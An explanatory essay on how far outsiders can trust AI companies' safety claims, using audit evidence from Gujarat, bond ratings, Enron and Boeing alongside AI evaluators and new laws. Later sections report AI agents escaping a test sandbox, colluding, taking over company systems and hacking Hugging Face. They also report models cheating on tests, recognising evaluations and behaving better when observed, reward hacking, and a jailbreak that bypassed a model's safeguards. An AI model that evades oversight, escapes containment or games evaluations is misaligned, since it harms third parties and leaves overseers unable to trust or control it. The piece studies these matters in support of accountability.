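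Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, gave a different reason. He said the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting a dangerous ability could have meant a ruinous delay. He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure. If he is right about the pressure, a strict promise can make a company's test results less trustworthy. Suppose a company with such a promise would report "no dangerous ability" 95 percent of the time when its system lacks the ability and 60 percent of the time when the system has it. A reader who was 50 percent confident that the ability was absent should be 61 percent confident after seeing the report. If dropping the promise cut the 60 percent to 20 percent, the same reader should be 83 percent confident.

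The reader would then know more about the danger but have less assurance that the company would do anything about it. In return, Anthropic committed to publishing reports every three to six months on the risks of its models and how it decided whether to go ahead. Whether that was a fair exchange depends on whether outsiders can act on the reports.

Gallagher's group, The Midas Project, tracks changes to AI companies' policies and is highly critical of them. Two of its cases show how much easier a number is to check than a description. In August 2025, xAI's framework ruled out releasing a model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on a particular test. A week later, the company released a coding model that had lied 71.9 percent of the time. xAI replied that the limit didn't apply to a coding model, but there was no need to argue about the score.

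In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated as highly capable in cybersecurity. Critics said OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards for such a model, to stop it acting in ways OpenAI didn't intend. OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety lead, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz thought the wording was clear. Outsiders could read the disputed sentence but had no way to settle what it committed OpenAI to.

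### What the law makes companies publish

Until recently, a company could avoid such arguments by publishing nothing. California's SB 53 now requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk and what it will do to reduce that risk, including when it uses the model internally. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 have very similar requirements, and SB 315 also requires independent audits.

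The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories promise to set measurable limits on the risks they will accept and to explain why those limits are safe. They have to give their safety frameworks to the EU's AI Office, so the regulator may see material that the public does not.

These laws don't cover everything a parent would want to know. The three American laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A chatbot that contributed to 60 separate suicides would probably fall outside that definition. The imaginary company could therefore legally publish a framework that never mentioned self-harm, and parents would still depend on what it chose to tell them.

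A law that punishes companies for breaking their own rules also gives them a reason to write rules that are hard to break. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate framework for legal compliance instead of submitting its main policy. Gallagher argues that this legally binding document is vague and that the company's detailed commitments now have no legal force. The policy analyst Dean Ball sees an advantage in leaving the details to companies, because the technology changes too quickly for legislators to choose the right tests. Lawmakers could accept his point and still require companies to state a measurable limit, publish each change with a reason, and keep the old versions online.

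### What whistleblowers add

Published documents don't show what a company left out, but an employee might know, as Frances Haugen did at Facebook. The possibility of a leak also affects companies that never have one. In the earlier example, with a one in ten chance of discovery, the penalty had to exceed $1 billion to deter a false reassurance. If protection for whistleblowers raised that chance to four in ten, just over $250 million would be enough. A company that expects its bad results to come out may also prefer to publish them first, with its own explanation.

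California's law protects employees who work on safety from retaliation if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Of the nine companies in the Index, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy, and even the best policies gave little detail about how the company would investigate a complaint. A good policy also doesn't guarantee that a company will treat employees well. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought Meta's policy was reasonable on paper, but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that barred a former employee from criticizing it.

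Several companies had no reported cases of retaliation. That could mean that they treat critics well, that nobody has dared to complain, or that journalists cover them less. Whistleblowers' evidence also needs care, since they may not know about later work that changes what it shows. A regulator who can ask the company for the rest of the file can judge a leak better than the public can.

### What should stay secret

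Publishing some information would do more harm than good. Teenagers who confide in a chatbot have a right to privacy, even if their conversations are the best evidence of how it responds to them. A full set of test questions about biological weapons might help someone build one. Publishing it could also make the test unreliable, because a company might train its next model on the answers. A detailed account of how a company guards its model weights might help someone steal them.

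Companies can usually publish a lot without revealing any of this. The imaginary company could publish how many of its chatbot's replies encouraged self-harm, and readers could not identify any child from the totals. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing one sample question from a secret test, with dangerous details blacked out if necessary. Wang and colleagues think companies could reveal more about how they keep their promises without harming their security or profits.

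When a detail is too dangerous to publish, STREAM still gives the company credit if an outside party has seen the detail and confirms what the company says. Readers have to trust that party instead, so they need to know who chose it, who paid it and how much it saw.

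## When an outside audit adds evidence

An external auditor examines a company's non-public information and reports a conclusion. The Youth AI Safety Institute's staff had only ordinary teen accounts when they tested ChatGPT, so their test was not an audit in this sense.

An auditor's approval is evidence of safety only if the auditor would probably have withheld it from an unsafe product. The auditor needs access to the records that would reveal a problem and the competence to recognize it. The auditor must also have nothing to gain by overlooking the problem and be free to report it.

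Suppose an independent auditor passes 90 percent of safe chatbots and 20 percent of unsafe ones. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 4.5, so it raises a reader's confidence that the imaginary company's chatbot is safe from 50 to 82 percent. An auditor whom the company chooses and pays may hope to be hired again, and so might pass 95 percent of safe chatbots and 70 percent of unsafe ones. A pass from this auditor raises the reader's confidence only to 58 percent, not much above the 54 percent after the company's own report.

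A failing result from either auditor is strong evidence that the product is unsafe. If the independent auditor fails it, the reader's confidence that it is safe drops from 50 to 11 percent. If the company's auditor fails it, that confidence drops to 14 percent, because the company's auditor fails 30 percent of unsafe products but only 5 percent of safe ones.

An independent audit adds little evidence if the auditor sees too little. If the company shows an honest auditor only the files it has selected, an unsafe product might pass 60 percent of the time, and a pass would raise the reader's confidence that the product is safe only to 60 percent. An auditor who doesn't understand how chatbots affect teenagers might pass 90 percent of safe and unsafe products alike, and then a pass is no evidence of safety.

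A company that can keep a failed audit secret can hire another auditor and try again. Suppose it tries up to three independent auditors whose mistakes are unrelated, and publishes the first pass. An unsafe chatbot then passes 49 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for a single audit. The published pass raises the reader's confidence that the chatbot is safe to 67 percent instead of 82.

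### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on choosing and paying auditors comes from factories. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute had been required to hire an auditor every year to measure their pollution and send the readings to the regulator. The rules were strict on paper. An auditing firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports.

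Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. At those prices, some auditors were probably writing down readings they had never taken.

The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups of about equal size. One group carried on as before. In the other, they assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover an honest audit. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

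Towards the end of the experiment, the engineers also made surprise checks at plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 93 percent of plants met the legal limit for particles in their smoke, and that 73 percent had readings between three quarters of the limit and the limit. The engineers found that 59 percent of the plants were over the limit. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant complied. A false reading just under the limit was probably safer for an auditor than a very low one, which might have attracted attention.

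Under the new system, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report a false pass. Some firms audited plants inside and outside the new system at the same time, and they reported more honestly at the plants inside it. The improvement therefore came from the system rather than from better auditors.

These figures give a rough estimate of how strong the evidence from a pass was. Under the old system, about 44 percent of readings were really over the limit, and auditors passed about two thirds of those. If they also passed every reading within the limit, a pass had a likelihood ratio of about 1.5. Under the new system, they passed about 14 percent of the readings over the limit, for a ratio of about 7. A reader who was 50 percent confident that a reading was within the limit would become 61 percent confident after a pass under the old system and 88 percent confident under the new. The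 estimate is rough because a plant's pollution can change between the auditor's visit and the engineers'.

Plants in the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, six months after the last audits. The reduction came from the dirtiest plants and was mostly in water pollution. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, perhaps because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

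Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. Higher pay without the repeat measurements would probably have done little, since auditors could have taken the money and kept inventing readings. The trial also lasted only two years, and the engineers might eventually have begun to collude with the auditors. The researchers tentatively estimated the cost of the new system at $1,300 per plant and the benefit of the cleaner air and water at $7,300.

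### Who pays for bond ratings

A bond rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. Rating agencies used to charge the investors who read their ratings. In 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds instead, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave higher ratings than S&P. After S&P switched, its ratings rose until the two agencies no longer differed. Safer bonds alone can't explain the rise, because Moody's was rating the same bonds.

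The rise was small, averaging about a fifth of a rating category, but it saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices. It occurred only among bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the conflict of interest caused the rise.

But higher ratings are not necessarily worse. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) reports that after agencies began charging issuers, their predictions of default became more accurate and timely relative to those of agencies that charged investors. An issuer may share more information with an agency it has hired. Both studies could be right if charging issuers makes an agency slightly more lenient but also gives it better access to information. An investor might reasonably prefer a slightly generous rating from a well-informed agency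 to a stricter one from an agency that knows less.

The effect of payment was much smaller here than in Gujarat, possibly because two famous agencies had more to lose from a reputation for leniency than dozens of obscure auditing firms. Even so, in the years before the 2008 financial crisis, both agencies gave top ratings to mortgage securities that later collapsed. Duflo and colleagues cite research on one agency, which found that the staff who monitored existing ratings judged such complex securities more accurately than the team closer to the business side. Moody's employees told the official inquiry into the crisis that their managers cared more about revenue and market share after the company listed its shares. Issuers had been paying for ratings for about 30 years by then, so payment by issuers can't be the whole explanation.

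### Enron's auditor and the inspectors who came later

Enron, an American energy company, filed for bankruptcy in December 2001, a few weeks after it cut its reported profits for 1997 to 2000 by almost $600 million. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the original figures. Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms and had staff working in Enron's offices, so it had both competence and access.

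Andersen had a great deal to lose by offending Enron. In 2000, it earned $25 million from auditing Enron and another $27 million from consulting and other work for the company. When Andersen's partners met in February 2001 to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client, they noted that the fees could reach $100 million a year. Carl Bass, an accounting expert at Andersen's headquarters, had objected to some of Enron's methods. Enron complained about him, and Andersen took him off its Enron work.

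Klein and Leffler's theory of reputation suggests that Andersen should have been careful, because its other clients together were worth far more to it than Enron was. But the partners who handled the Enron account depended heavily on it, while the whole firm shared the risk to its reputation. Clients deserted Andersen in 2002 after news that its staff had destroyed Enron documents, and the firm collapsed.

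Congress responded that year by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which decides who may audit listed companies, investigates auditors and can fine them. It inspects the largest audit firms every year and re-examines some of their audits, much as the engineers in Gujarat repeated some of the auditors' measurements. Congress also limited the consulting that auditors can sell to the companies they audit. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, though the law gave that task to directors from outside the management. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, had argued that companies should have to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it.

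PCAOB inspections seem to have improved audits. In 2016 the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign auditors of companies listed in America, some in countries that admitted the PCAOB's inspectors and some in countries that kept them out. Auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect warned more often that a client might not survive, and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. Countries that admit inspectors may differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment. Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett found in 2020 that share prices responded more strongly to companies' earnings news after inspections began. Investors apparently believed the figures more, though that doesn't prove they were more accurate.

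In 2023, the inspectors still judged that auditors had not gathered enough evidence for their opinion in 46 percent of the audits they reviewed. That share overstates the problem, because inspectors choose many risky audits, and a client's accounts can be correct even if the auditor did too little work. A recheck also has to be a surprise. Staff at the accounting firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, with help from people at the PCAOB, and used them to revise the files for those audits. The Securities and Exchange Commission fined KPMG $50 million in 2019.

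### The Boeing 737 MAX

Andersen's staff at least worked for a different company from the one they were checking. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft manufacturers' own employees carry out many safety checks on the agency's behalf. These employees know the aircraft better than any outsider, and the FAA could not easily hire enough engineers to replace them. By the time of the 737 MAX, an FAA office with a few dozen staff oversaw about 1,500 such employees at Boeing.

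Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Each time, new flight-control software had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly in a simulator in 2012, and had considered the result catastrophic. At least four Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about this, but none told the FAA.

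An internal Boeing survey in 2016 may help to explain such silence. Of the respondents who did this work, 39 percent had perceived possible undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. They had excellent access and the right training, but Boeing decided their pay and careers.

The FAA has delegated checks for decades, during which flying became much safer, so the crashes don't show that delegation always fails. Delegation is easier to defend for routine work that a regulator can sample and repeat than for a new system that only its maker understands. Most of the technology in an advanced AI model is new and understood only by its maker.

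### How much AI auditors see

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" showing how much an auditor has to take on trust. At the first level, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system. At the second, they see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. Auditors would take still less on trust at the third and fourth levels, and at the fourth they could rule out any serious deception by the company.

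The proposal recommends the first level for advanced AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The third and fourth are not yet feasible, for technical and organizational reasons. For now, even a good audit depends partly on the company's honesty, so passing one doesn't prove that the company isn't lying.

Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover addiction and self-harm as well as misuse, unintended behaviour and theft. An auditor following their plan could therefore examine the imaginary company's statement about teenagers, which American laws on catastrophic risk don't cover. They also warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks because companies keep changing their models. They want each report to state the conditions under which it holds, so that readers can tell when it no longer applies.

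Outside testing is still a small part of what companies report. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that the companies had run 68 percent of them. The outside evaluators were few, and the same ones appeared in several companies' cards, so a flaw in one evaluator's methods could affect many reports.

Counting evaluations understates how much the outside ones matter. In the running example, the company would need nine separate reports of its own to change a reader's belief as much as one independent audit would, and reports from the same company are rarely separate evidence.

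Until recently, most outside evaluators saw a model only when it was finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of finished models could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deception and similar behaviour, wants evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. Apollo hopes to do this work itself and so would benefit from the proposal, but anyone can check its point about timing.

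Amodei promised evaluators employee-level access to Anthropic in September 2026, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo and METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers could lose control of their systems. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but wrote that the agreements did not provide the access Altman had promised.

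Even full access to documents may not be enough. For *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko interviewed Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo said that an auditor with a million documents can get as little done as one with none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. But he also worried that auditors who share an office and Friday drinks with the staff will find it hard to criticize them. The law professor Lilian Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". These concerns conflict because the people who can explain a company's files are the same people an auditor might come to like. A company could rotate its auditors, or ask a second team that never visits the office to review what the first team wrote.

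Anthropic says its evaluators may publish their findings, but it keeps the right to remove material that is legally privileged, proprietary or security-sensitive. It has promised not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Outsiders can't easily check that promise, because they don't see what was removed. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks companies to put a time limit on redactions and to let evaluators speak directly to company boards. An evaluator could also state publicly whether the removed passages would change a reader's conclusion.

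Companies have real secrets to protect, and evaluators can take precautions against leaking them. METR (2026) describes sorting information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers who work directly on an unreleased model know about it, and they refer to it by a codename.

### Who pays AI evaluators

METR's finances look quite different from Andersen's. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR takes no payment for its evaluations. METR relies mainly on donations and refuses them from employees of the leading AI companies. It does accept access to models and free tokens, the units companies use to measure and charge for the use of their models.

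Companies may have more influence over METR through access than they would through money. Of the 15 evaluation reports on its list, METR produced 12 in partnership with a developer. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, Chinese systems that anyone can download. To examine an American company's unreleased model, METR needs the company's permission, which the company can refuse next time. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* lists companies' willingness to grant access among the things any auditing role for METR would depend on.

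Transluce, another nonprofit evaluator, handles donations differently. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that 32 percent of its 2025 revenue came from Anthropic employees' personal holdings and 6 percent from OpenAI employees'. Transluce took nothing from the companies themselves, had carried out no paid evaluations when it last updated the policy, and lets no funder control what it publishes. Donors who own Anthropic shares would still lose money if a damning report hurt the company, though people who fund an AI evaluator may want it to be strict. Readers can't tell from the disclosure which motive is stronger, but it gives them a reason to seek a second opinion on Anthropic from an evaluator with other donors.

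Critics object to evaluators' personal ties as well as their funding. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that some White House officials and AI executives considered existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR said he joined after the investigation had ended. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, notes that METR acknowledges its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, some of whom work in the same research centre. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has.

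METR deserves some credit for publishing the facts its critics use. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been small, and that people from the leading companies are well suited to testing models. Somebody who has never worked with such people may not know what to look for. But the field's small size excuses only some ties, because a spouse's job or a shared office is easier to avoid than a former employer.

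Several evaluators have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has put a lot of money into AI safety. Critics therefore suspect the same people of exaggerating the dangers of AI and of going easy on AI companies. Both suspicions could be right, because an evaluator could be too gloomy about AI in general and too kind to the company where its friends work. A reader could trust such an evaluator more when it reports a specific, checkable fault at that company than when it predicts a catastrophe or says the company is better than its rivals.

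The AI Evaluator Forum, which has 12 member organizations, wrote a standard called AEF-1 to address these problems. Among other things, it requires evaluators to publish a conflict-of-interest policy. The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman is unconvinced. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) traces connections between the Forum's members, the AI industry and the foundations that support both AI safety research and evaluators. A follow-up, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), argues that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that the standard can't stop an evaluator from worrying about whether a company will invite it back.

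An auditor's worry about being invited back is the hardest concern to address through disclosure, because it is a private thought. In Gujarat, the researchers removed the worry by assigning auditors at random. A regulator could do something similar for AI by charging every large developer a fee, paying evaluators from those fees, and choosing each model's evaluator at random. A second evaluator could repeat a random sample of the tests. Brundage and colleagues recommend exploring ways to make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and those companies, and a body like the PCAOB to oversee AI auditors.

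Assigning evaluators by lottery would be difficult while there are only a dozen or so serious ones, many with different specialities. A new evaluator also needs time to understand a company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in such cases. The evaluator would then know the company well, but its next contract would still not depend on the company's goodwill.

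Evaluators also gain if people believe that AI needs more evaluation. Leaders of several evaluation groups signed the Forum's letter, which calls on every leading AI company to admit such groups. Their interest is a reason to be careful with their general arguments for more audits, but a much weaker reason to doubt an unfavourable test result, especially if the evaluator publishes enough detail for a competitor to repeat the test.

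### Whether outsiders know enough

Companies sometimes say that outsiders don't understand their systems well enough to judge them, and this is partly true. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) explains how an evaluator can underestimate a model by using the wrong harness, the software that gives a model its tools and memory. The amount of computing matters too. When Britain's AI Security Institute let models use ten times as many tokens on simulated computer attacks, their performance improved by up to 59 percent and was still rising at the largest budget. An evaluator who runs out of free tokens may therefore report that a model is less dangerous than it is.

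But the same document also describes outsiders finding serious problems. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. It cut the estimate to about six hours after its reviewers noticed that the model had cheated on some of the tests. The AI Security Institute found a single method of attack that bypassed GPT-5.5's safeguards on all the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had supplied. Outsiders with enough access and computing power can evidently correct a score or defeat a safeguard. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives protection against blind spots as one reason for inviting outside testers.

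OpenAI's playbook asks evaluators to state what claim a test supports, which version of the model they used, how much computing power they allowed and how they looked for cheating. This is good advice, and readers can use it as a checklist for any evaluation. However, the playbook doesn't discuss who should choose or pay the evaluator. It also asks evaluators of OpenAI's models to run at least one test through Codex, the company's coding tool. That is reasonable because many customers use Codex, as long as evaluators can also add tests that OpenAI would not have chosen.

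A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, which is a problem for insiders and outsiders alike. Apollo gave GPT-5.5 a reason to do badly on purpose by letting it know that high scores might block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52 percent of the samples its reasoning showed signs that it suspected its behaviour was being tested, compared with none when it had no such reason. In August 2026, Transluce reported that models gave slightly more cautious answers when they thought they were talking to an AI company's employee. Older models sometimes revealed in their reasoning that they had recognized the person, but newer ones do not. Transluce's head, Jacob Steinhardt, told Krywko that the field doesn't really know how to solve the problem.

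This problem weakens even an independent audit. Suppose an unsafe chatbot recognizes the auditor's test half the time and, when it does, behaves well enough to pass as often as a safe one. It now passes 55 percent of the time instead of 20, so a pass raises a reader's confidence that the chatbot is safe from 50 to only 62 percent, although the auditor is as honest and skilled as before. Chiodo would sample what models do when they don't expect to be observed. Steinhardt objects that checking a random sample of real conversations doesn't reveal new dangers before they occur. The imaginary company could let its auditor both test the next version in advance and read a random sample of real conversations with the names removed.

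### When an audit becomes a form to fill in

Gujarat's old audit system set qualifications for auditors, a standard report, three visits a year and penalties for cheating. Almost everyone involved still thought the results were useless, and the regulator barely looked at them. More rules of the same kind would have made the reports longer, but the numbers would still have been invented. The new system worked better because somebody went back to the factory and measured again.

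AI audits could have the same problem. Krywko reports that no standard exists for a rigorous AI audit, and writing one creates a risk that auditors will do only what it lists. Brundage and colleagues want a standard procedure so that readers can compare audits, but they would let auditors choose their own tests and follow up on what they find. The body that oversees the auditors would also need the power to withdraw their accreditation.

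Readers can look for a pattern like the one that exposed the auditors in Gujarat. If many companies' models scored just below the level that triggers extra safeguards under their safety frameworks, and hardly any scored just above it, the companies or their auditors would probably be adjusting the tests. One result just under the limit doesn't prove this, since a safe model can score there by chance. An overseer who suspected such a pattern could choose a few of the models at random and have a different evaluator repeat the tests without warning.

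## What happens after a problem is found

An auditor can find a dangerous fault in a product but have no power to make the company fix it. Whether the company has to act depends on *accountability*. Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration, proposed a definition in 2007 that many others have adopted. Under it, a company is accountable if it has to explain its conduct to a person or body entitled to question it and judge its answers, and if it may face consequences. A company that publishes a lot of information but answers only to critics it can ignore is open but not accountable.

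Accountability also affects how much outsiders should trust a company's assurances before anything has gone wrong. A company that faces a penalty for false assurances has a reason to make sure its assurances are true. In the earlier example, protecting whistleblowers cut the penalty needed to deter a false reassurance from $1 billion to about $250 million, assuming that every discovered falsehood led to a penalty. If only one in four does, the penalty has to exceed $1 billion again. Better audits do little to deter false reassurances if nobody acts on the findings.

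### How often companies respond in public

In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by the Belfer Center in November 2026, Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for signs that AI companies act on outsiders' findings. They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 separate findings about leading models. Of these, 211 were bad results about a particular model or developer that might count as safety hazards under the companies' own safety frameworks.

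The researchers then searched for how each company had responded to the 179 findings that met their preset criteria for significant risk. They counted a response only if it was proportionate to the risk and the company had publicly described a specific step, such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access, and had said which finding prompted it. They found no such response to 154 of the 179 findings (86 percent). They found some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 bad results, and only one case involved binding action.

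Companies responded publicly to 14 percent of the findings. They may also have fixed problems among the other 86 percent, but the method can't detect a fix that a company made without crediting anyone. The share of problems fixed could therefore be anywhere from about 14 percent, if companies always give credit for fixes, to 100 percent.

Companies can have decent reasons for fixing a problem quietly. A public notice may help attackers find the fault in older versions, and a company that was about to replace the model may see no need to announce the fix. A lawyer might also advise against crediting an outsider, because doing so confirms that the fault existed. But a published response doesn't prove that the fix worked, so some of the 14 percent may still be faulty.

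Casper also helped write the proposal for AI audits by Brundage and colleagues, so he had already argued for stronger outside checks. But he and his co-authors claim only that there is limited *public* evidence that companies respond consistently, and their figures support that. A parent who reads that an evaluator has found a fault in a chatbot usually can't find out whether the company has fixed it.

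### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most closely studied AI failure of 2026 shows how much a company may explain even when hardly anyone can force it to. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their safeguards off. The AI agents were supposed to stay inside a closed environment, but many got out and, over several days, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

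Hugging Face's staff were the first to detect the intruder, and they shut it out and told law enforcement. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported on July 16 that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, but the company didn't know whose system it was. Five days later, OpenAI said the attacking agents were its own.

Accounts differ on how OpenAI found out. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said that its own security team had discovered the activity. In a longer account in August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI said that a security alert on July 19 had led staff to the agents, and that they made the connection to Hugging Face the next day. But two people told Reuters that OpenAI realized its agent was responsible only after Hugging Face's post, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for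 hack for a week*. Both accounts could be partly right, since reading the post may have helped staff understand the alert sooner. In either case, Hugging Face had already stopped the attack by the time OpenAI found out.

OpenAI's explanation became fuller and less flattering over the following weeks. On July 28 it added that the agents had also used other people's accounts on four other services. On August 26 it disclosed that a team had seen an agent reaching the internet and using an unauthorized message board in late May. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know how significant what the team had seen was. The company had not run its usual monitoring on the tests. It calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Its training may also have encouraged the behaviour.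 Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes an agent that received a reward for copying an answer it was supposed to work out.

These admissions are more convincing because they went against the company's interest, but they came after outsiders had pressed for them. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, had asked OpenAI to release the details and to provide $100 million in computing power for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

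Some critics thought OpenAI put too much of the blame on the agents in its early account. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that switching off safeguards is "a human decision". A company can't be accountable for a decision if everyone attributes it to the company's software. OpenAI partly answered this objection in its August account, where it called the incident a "warning shot" and said that it should never have occurred.

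### What the outside investigation could establish

OpenAI also let two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, investigate at its offices for six days. They went through about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had first said the agents were looking for the test's solutions, but the investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

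But OpenAI decided what the investigators would look at. It limited them to the period from June 26 to July 13, which left out the earlier signs in May and the week in which the agents took over some of OpenAI's systems. It also excluded from the investigation how it had handled the incident and whether its remedies would work. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, though METR stated that nothing important to its conclusions had been removed, apart from cases marked in the text. OpenAI was helpful in other ways. It had planned a two-day visit, and it invited the investigators back twice when they wanted more data.

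The records were so long that the investigators had to leave most of the reading to AI agents. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis, but they weren't confident they would have noticed any.

The investigators also acknowledged in a footnote to the report that their work might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident, and that this concern had influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They stood by their substantive conclusions. Their worry was reasonable, because outsiders would learn little without invitations, but investigators with a legal right to enter would not have had to consider it.

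According to The Decoder, METR has since said that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Investigators would trace the misbehaviour to its causes in training and assess whether the developer's planned remedies would reliably remove those causes.

Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* that the public knows about such failures only because companies chose to reveal them. This is not quite true of the OpenAI case, since Hugging Face had already reported the attack, though it might never have learned who was behind it. The claim fits Anthropic's case better, because nobody had detected that its models had broken into three companies until Anthropic checked its own records months later, after OpenAI's announcement.

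### Investigations and lawsuits

OpenAI withdrew the model mainly responsible for the attack, paused one stage of training on its newest models, and in late August still had its largest planned training run on hold. Giving up months of progress is fairly strong evidence that the company took the incident seriously. OpenAI also now expects staff who receive a severe alert to stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. But OpenAI set these measures itself and can relax them, so they don't make it answerable to anyone else.

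State governments then began to demand answers. A group of attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, wrote to OpenAI in August, and the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena on August 24. California sued on November 16. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the state accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. The state calls this a public nuisance, the same kind of claim New Mexico won against Meta. It wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices it objects to.

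OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognizing when agents depart from their instructions. He said it would also keep working with the attorney general on standards for the whole industry.

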